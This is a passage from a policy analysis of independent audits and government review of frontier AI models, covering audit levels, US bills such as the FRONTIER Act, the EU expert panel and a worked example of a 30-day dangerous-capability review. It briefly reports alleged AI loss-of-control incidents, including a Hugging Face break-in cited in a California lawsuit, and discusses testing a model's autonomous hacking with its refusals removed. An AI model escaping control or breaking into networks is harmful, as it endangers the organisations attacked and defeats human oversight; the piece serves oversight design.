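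At AAL-3, auditors assume even less and examine all the relevant systems and processes. An AAL-4 audit could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither level is feasible yet, and the paper calls for research and trials to develop both.

On this scale, no current audit is guaranteed to discover that a developer is misleading the auditors. The courts and boards that review spying have no such guarantee either. METR's arrangement with Anthropic looks like a step towards AAL-2, while OpenAI's pilots seem closer to AAL-1 because each covers only part of what the company does.

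The paper also recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between audit work and jobs at AI companies. A separate body would check the auditors, as one already checks the accountants who audit American public companies. Findings would lapse automatically when the facts behind them changed. Some contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably get more work if developers followed the paper's advice. The recommendations still make sense, but neither the benefits nor the cost of each level has been tested as the Gujarat reforms were.

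### Leaks and costs

Developers worry that evaluators will take their secrets to competitors. An evaluator could do this without meaning to, because they can't forget how one company solved a problem when they visit another. Even with only grey-box access, an evaluator may be able to work out a model's size and design from the probabilities it assigns to words. An evaluator who can switch off safeguards also learns things that would help a criminal.

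Hackers might also steal secrets from the evaluators. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes they didn't reach anything sensitive.

Evaluators can study secrets without taking them away. Charnock and colleagues describe software that lets evaluators run detailed tests on a model without getting a copy of it. Companies can also provide secure reading rooms and temporary accounts, and log every file an evaluator opens. Secure enclaves, protected computing systems that keep each side's data hidden from the other, could offer more protection but are still cumbersome. METR's staff at Anthropic use company hardware, which probably removes much of the risk.

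Some protections against leaks would make evaluation worse. One proposal reported by Reuters would have company employees watch evaluators as they work. That might prevent leaks, but few people would admit to a safety problem in front of a colleague.

Evaluations also take up employees' time and can delay a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and using standard terms, so that the two sides spend less time negotiating. They think these measures can probably make the burden manageable, but they don't estimate its size.

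If a report describes a weakness that hackers could use, the company has a good reason to see it before the public does. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) says that OpenAI's published principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. Without a deadline, though, a slow repair could delay a report indefinitely. Setting one, with an exception only for details that would help an attacker, would prevent most of that delay.

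### What the Accord and the law require

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. They agreed to have internal safety controls, an internal team responsible for them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the work. The companies choose their own auditors.

OpenAI says its pilot supports its commitments under the Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz finds this plausible, so the Accord may have given OpenAI a standard easier to meet than Altman's promise.

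States can add legal duties. California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require auditors of AI systems to enrol with a state agency, and would let the public report auditors' misconduct. The register would make bad auditors easier to identify, but wouldn't by itself make developers hire good ones. California has also sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. If the case goes ahead, a court could order OpenAI to produce records it can currently keep from its assessors.

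The European Union has gone further by connecting independent experts to a regulator. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission selects a scientific panel of up to 60 experts for renewable two-year terms. Members must be independent of AI developers, publish a declaration of their interests and take no instructions from anyone. Their terms are shorter than any in the earlier cases, so members who want to stay may worry about displeasing the Commission, but the developers have no say in their reappointment.

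If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send a formal alert to the Commission's AI Office. It can also ask the Commission to demand information from the developer. The Commission can then evaluate the model and, if necessary, restrict it or order its withdrawal. METR and Apollo have no comparable legal backing. But the panel's members don't work inside AI companies, so they may first hear about a hidden problem from an evaluator who does, if the evaluator's contract allows it to tell them.

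## Proposals for an independent body to review frontier AI

AI developers can refuse both outside evaluators and the NSA's review under Executive Order 14409. Members of Congress and researchers have proposed reviews that developers couldn't refuse. Some of these reviews would test each model before its release, while others would audit the developer at least once a year.

None of the bills had become law by early December 2026. Sponsors would have to reintroduce any that haven't passed when the current Congress ends in January. Democrats will then control both chambers. More than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). But some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special panel on AI because it would take work away from their committees. President Trump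 has also objected to anything that could hinder the industry (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026).

### Bills to test models before release

In July, Senator Mark Warner introduced S. 5061, a bill that would set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside NIST, the government's measurement agency. Agency heads would pick the board's members, according to the text published by the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026). The board would develop tests for dangerous abilities. Developers would have to give the NSA a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, at least 21 days before release. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), a summary on a bill-tracking site, adds that a developer that didn't comply would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available.

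But the NSA could only share guidance about what it found. A developer would have to hand over its model but could ignore the results. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding, calls this "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime". The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on 21 July, according to PolicySoup's *Improve the tracking and processing of security and safety incidents and risks* (2026).

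Warner's later bill would create an AI Safety Board and require access to models 45 days before release. A Republican objection blocked it on 29 September. Warner promised to keep pushing for it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

That same day, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that senators might not even introduce a joint bill before the November election. Earlier that month, Senate negotiators had wanted to give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. Their draft would also have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

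The American AI Security Act, which Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler introduced in the House on 10 November, would give the NSA more power than Warner's July bill would. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before first releasing it and before releasing a substantially modified version. They would also have to provide information about the model's training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days for the review and could take 30 more.

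The developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before release. But if the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead with the release. The House Energy and Commerce Committee and the House Intelligence Committee now have the bill.

An earlier bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal would make developers submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing before selling them. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the testing would be mandatory above a set amount of computing power.

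*Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a separate proposal. The article appeared in November, after a series of technology outages, which suggests that the board would investigate failures after they happen. Such investigations could help explain what went wrong but wouldn't stop a dangerous release.

### What the FRONTIER Act would audit

The FRONTIER Act would check developers rather than approve models one by one. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in the House in July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill would set up two kinds of review (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

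Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their published safety framework. The largest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also have to hire an "independent verification organization". This verifier would judge whether the company's framework and safeguards are good enough and report at least every six months.

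A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers, but each developer would choose its own. This leaves much of the problem that the Gujarat experiment found when factories chose their own auditors. But the bill gives verifiers a reason to be strict. A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had passed turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make. However, verifiers would be immune from almost all lawsuits over disasters.

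The access rules are much stronger than those in OpenAI's current pilots. Verifiers could talk to employees and see unredacted records and systems, and they would have to report any significant limit on what they saw. They would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, which would make it harder for a developer to get a finding removed before the government saw it, as MI5 did with IPCO's draft on Agent X.

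*FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, explains that safeguards are good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model expected to bring $20 billion in benefits would pass even with a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, because the expected loss is $10 billion. A verifier would also have to estimate the benefits, which the developer has an incentive to exaggerate.

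The bill covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Under Secretary could raise that number but not lower it, so officials couldn't add a smaller model that turned out to be just as dangerous.

Neither review would have to finish before a release. If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that the government would see a lot but could act only on large events.

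Some supporters of mandatory audits may not support the FRONTIER Act, because it would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as audits, risk disclosure and incident reports. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition calls for compulsory independent audits but also wants states to keep the right to set stricter rules.

### Research centres and a board with a veto

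In October, the Federation of American Scientists proposed keeping the NSA's classified review but adding outside assessors. It objects that the NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, with nobody qualified to catch its mistakes. Under the proposal, the Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's national security centre or MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. Such centres are private or university-run organisations that work mainly for the government. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they wouldn't depend on AI developers for money.

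Federal agencies would still make the final decision, and the NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would choose and fund the assessors. The proposal would therefore protect the assessment from developers much better than from the government. Having another department choose the centre would reduce this problem, and so would publishing each centre's conclusion before the NSA decided. The proposal remains a recommendation, and the executive order doesn't require anything like it.

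*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers what should happen if the US government took over the development of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, without saying whether the government should do so. It proposes a board of technical experts whom Congress would empower to approve or block important decisions, such as training a new model or giving an existing one more permissions. At set points, the project could continue only after making a positive case that it was safe.

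Technical staff would have to report to the board at regular intervals, whenever they increased computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model showed any of the abilities on a list. For urgent warnings, the paper suggests copying CRITIC, the government's system for sending critical intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery times from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

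Staff who disagreed with a decision could remain anonymous by having a representative argue for them. This seems useful outside a government project too. At OpenAI, for example, a representative could raise an employee's concern without the employee having to contact an evaluator.

### The proposals side by side

In the table, "not specified" means that a bill's text doesn't address the point, and a dash means that published summaries of a proposal leave it open. Warner's September bill would require 45 days of access instead of 21. The proposed cyber and AI review board has not yet been described in enough detail to compare.

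| | Warner's July bill | American AI Security Act | FRONTIER Act | Research centres | Technical board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | Agency heads pick the board | President picks the NSA Director, with Senate approval | Commerce Secretary picks the Under Secretary; developers pick verifiers | Defense Department picks the centres | — |
| Terms and removal | — | — | Not specified for the Under Secretary; verifiers can lose their licences | — | — |
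| Opposing voice | — | — | Not specified | — | A representative for staff who dissent |
| Staff | NIST and the NSA | NSA | Verifiers' employees and subcontractors | Centres' technical staff | Separate audit and risk teams |
| Access | Model weights 21 days before release | Model, training information, safety tests and release plans | Unredacted records, systems and employees | — | Regular and urgent reports from technical staff |
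| Power | NSA can give guidance | Release generally depends on following NSA recommendations | Verifiers recommend; the Secretary can suspend a model in an emergency | Centres assess; agencies decide | Can block training or new permissions |
| Default at the deadline | Developer can release | Developer can release | No approval needed; emergency orders lapse | — | Project stops unless it makes a case for safety |
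| Publication | Public register of models | — | Redacted reports within 30 days | Criteria for choosing trusted partners | — |

The American AI Security Act and the FRONTIER Act would both let officials stop a model, but the president can dismiss those officials. The technical board might be more independent, depending on how its members get and keep their seats.

### An invented review on a 30-day clock

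None of these bodies has reviewed a model, so an invented case is the easiest way to see how the rules would work. It rests on these assumptions:

1. A panel has five members, and any decision needs three votes.
2. A model is dangerous if it breaks into a realistic company network, without human help, in at least 20% of attempts.
3. The developer reports 12 successes in 100 attempts and says the model is below the threshold.
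4. Eight staff work full time on the review. Three of them are a security-cleared opposing team whose job is to prove the developer wrong.
5. The panel's computers can run ten attempts a day.
6. The developer must hand over what the staff request, but pays no penalty for being slow.

By day 3 the staff have asked for five things:

- the version the developer plans to release, and a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests,
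- records of all the hacking tests the developer ran, including any it abandoned,
- full logs of the 100 attempts,
- a list of changes to the model since those tests, and
- a signed statement from a named executive disclosing any facts that count against the claim.

They also interview the employees who ran the tests, without managers in the room.

The logs show that the developer's figure is accurate but that the test was easy to pass. The model had only one hour for each attempt and sometimes refused to try. The opposing team wants to give it eight hours per attempt and use the version that doesn't refuse. The developer takes until day 15 to supply that version, so testing starts on day 16.

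By day 30 the model has succeeded in 36 of 150 attempts, or 24%. The margin of error is about seven percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 17% to 31%.

The opposing team argues that a patient criminal would give the model more than an hour and find a way around its refusals. The developer answers that the public will never get the version without refusals. Both have a point. To settle the disagreement, the panel would need to test separately how easily someone could get around the safeguards.

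Three members vote that the review is unfinished. Two dissent and would approve the release because they think the developer's own test is closer to how people will use the model. Every member signs a short explanation of their decision and what evidence would change their mind. The opposing team's report goes into the record unedited, and the developer can add a reply but can't remove a finding.

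A week later the panel publishes the claim, the threshold, both success rates, the votes and the reasons. It also reports that the developer took 12 days to supply the right version. It keeps the design of the test network and the model's hacking methods secret.

### What happens on day 30

If the measured rate stays at 24%, the panel needs about 440 attempts to shrink the margin of error to four percentage points and rule out a true rate of 20%. At ten attempts a day, it will reach that total on day 59.

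Under a rule that allows release at the deadline, the public gets the model on day 31 even though the best estimate puts it above the danger threshold. The developer's slowness contributed to this outcome, because 12 more days of testing would have allowed 120 more attempts. Executive Order 14409 allows release at the deadline and provides no extension.

The American AI Security Act has the same default, but the NSA could extend the review to day 60. That is just long enough in this case, but it wouldn't be if the developer took two days longer to supply the model. A developer could therefore still stall until the review period ended, unless the regulations prevented it.

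Stopping the clock while the panel waits for the developer would add the 12 lost days and move the deadline to day 42. The developer would no longer gain from delay, but by then the panel would have run only 270 attempts and still couldn't quite rule out 20%. Some reviews take longer than 30 days, whoever is at fault.

If release requires approval, as in Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal, the developer has to wait until day 59. The developer then has a strong reason to answer quickly, but the reviewers have less reason to hurry. An official who wanted to hurt the company could also delay release by repeatedly asking for more tests.

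Suppose that waiting the extra 29 days would forgo $200 million in benefits, and that releasing a dangerous model early would cause $2 billion in damage on average. Waiting is then worthwhile if the model has more than a 10% chance of being dangerous. After the panel's tests, that chance would be well above 50%, but on day 1, with only the developer's 12% to go on, it might have been much lower. A law could therefore allow release at the deadline unless the tests so far pointed to danger.

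The panel could also use more computers. With enough to make 30 attempts a day, it would finish on day 30 despite the late start. The extra computers would probably cost less than delaying a major release for a month, but if the developer supplied them, it would control the speed of its own review.

### How many reviewers it would take

A 30-day review has roughly 22 weekdays, so eight people working on it full-time would spend about 176 working days. If preparing the tests and writing up the results takes another 44, the total is 220. If each person works 200 days a year but spends a quarter of them keeping the tests up to date, 150 are left for reviews. Each review would then take the equivalent of about 1.5 people working full-time for a year.

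Twelve reviews a year would need about 18 people, and 30 would need 44. If half of the twelve needed a 30-day extension, the number of people would rise from 18 to about 25.

Even a staff of 18 would sometimes be too small, because releases don't arrive evenly. If twelve models a year arrive at random times, three or more will arrive in the same month about once a year. Three simultaneous reviews need 24 people, so a staff of 18 would have to rush or leave one unfinished. If the rules allow release at the deadline, developers might benefit from releasing at the same time as their competitors.

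The biggest uncertainty is what counts as a new model. The American AI Security Act would also require a review after a substantial modification. If each of the twelve models needed two more reviews in a year, the panel would have 36 reviews and need about 53 people, even without extensions. That is still well below the 130 employees the US nuclear safety board can have, but the panel's staff would all have to be specialists.

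### Finding experts who can read the secrets

Most people who can review frontier AI have worked for an AI company or would like to. Barring all of them would leave the panel with reviewers who miss obvious tricks. A narrower rule could bar people from reviewing any company they recently worked for or still own shares in, and make them wait before taking a job at a company they have reviewed. Someone who used to work at one developer might be too harsh on its rivals, which is another reason for the panel to publish its votes and explain them.

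The research centres could supply some staff, and a law could let the panel pay more than ordinary government salaries. The FRONTIER Act would have Congress's auditor report every year on whether there were enough verifiers and whether they were independent of the industry. These reports would reveal a shortage of experts early, though they wouldn't create new ones.

MeriTalk reports that Gottheimer argues outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. He is probably right about capacity. Whether reviewers need clearances depends partly on how the review is designed, because they mostly need to see companies' commercial secrets. The FRONTIER Act would protect those secrets with confidentiality rules and doesn't require verifiers to have a clearance.

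Panel members would still need clearances for tests that revealed how the NSA breaks into networks. An independent tribunal could review clearance refusals, so that an agency couldn't use them to keep out critics. The panel could also handle classified tests separately, so that a member without a clearance could vote on everything else.

### Delay while rivals advance

American opponents of regulation say any restriction would give China the upper hand, according to Reuters' *'I'm not a doomer'*. Companies also worry about the burden of audits. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a complaint about the "aggressive auditing regime" in the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act.

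If a developer has to wait a month before each release, the delays don't add up, because it can keep training its next model in the meantime. If it finishes a model every three months and each waits 30 days, every model comes out 30 days late. The developer loses sales during the wait but may keep its technical lead.

This reply is weaker if the review also covers models used inside a company. Developers increasingly use their models to write code, so keeping a model from employees would slow research. But Hastings-Woodhouse points out that serious risks can arise during training or internal use, as they did in the Hugging Face break-in. Congress may have to choose between a review that causes little delay but misses such risks and one that slows developers down.

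Acting only after something goes wrong would avoid the delay. Reuters reports that Warner had doubts about a bipartisan bill backed by Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz because so much of it dealt with disclosing incidents after they happened. "We can't wait to have an incident", he said. Incident reports help in designing better tests, but they can't protect the people harmed by the first incident.

### Refusals for political reasons

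The objection about political abuse is probably the hardest to answer, because one case already worries people. Anthropic got its supply-chain label in a dispute over the Defense Department's demand to use its models without restrictions, including to surveil Americans and run fully autonomous weapons, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026). In their August letter, Warner and his colleagues also complained about unpredictable federal handling of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). An official who could veto a release would have much more leverage in such a dispute.

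The U.S. House bill has the most detailed safeguards against this. The Commerce Secretary would have to justify a final order in writing and notify Congress of any order within three days. A developer could get a hearing, where the Secretary would have to show that the evidence supported the order. Final orders would become public, with redactions, and a court could overturn them. The bill would also make these orders the only way for anyone in government, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

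Two large gaps remain. Courts generally couldn't review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, so an official could stop a model for up to 45 days with little risk of a judge intervening. That's a long time for a company whose competitors release new models every few months. Officials could also avoid the whole procedure by giving another reason for their actions, such as a contract dispute.

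An independent panel would be a better safeguard if its members couldn't lose their jobs for approving an unpopular company's model. But after *Trump v. Slaughter*, US courts would probably let the president dismiss the members of an executive panel that could block a company from releasing a model. Nine months before that ruling, Hastings-Woodhouse proposed a board with binding powers.

Instead of giving the panel a veto, Congress could require officials to ask a court to stop a release, with the panel's findings as evidence. Federal judges serve for life, and unlike the targets of surveillance, the developer would be in court to argue its side. The president might still dismiss panel members, but he couldn't block a model without convincing a judge. The court would need technical help, a fast procedure, and a rule for what happens to the model while the case is pending.
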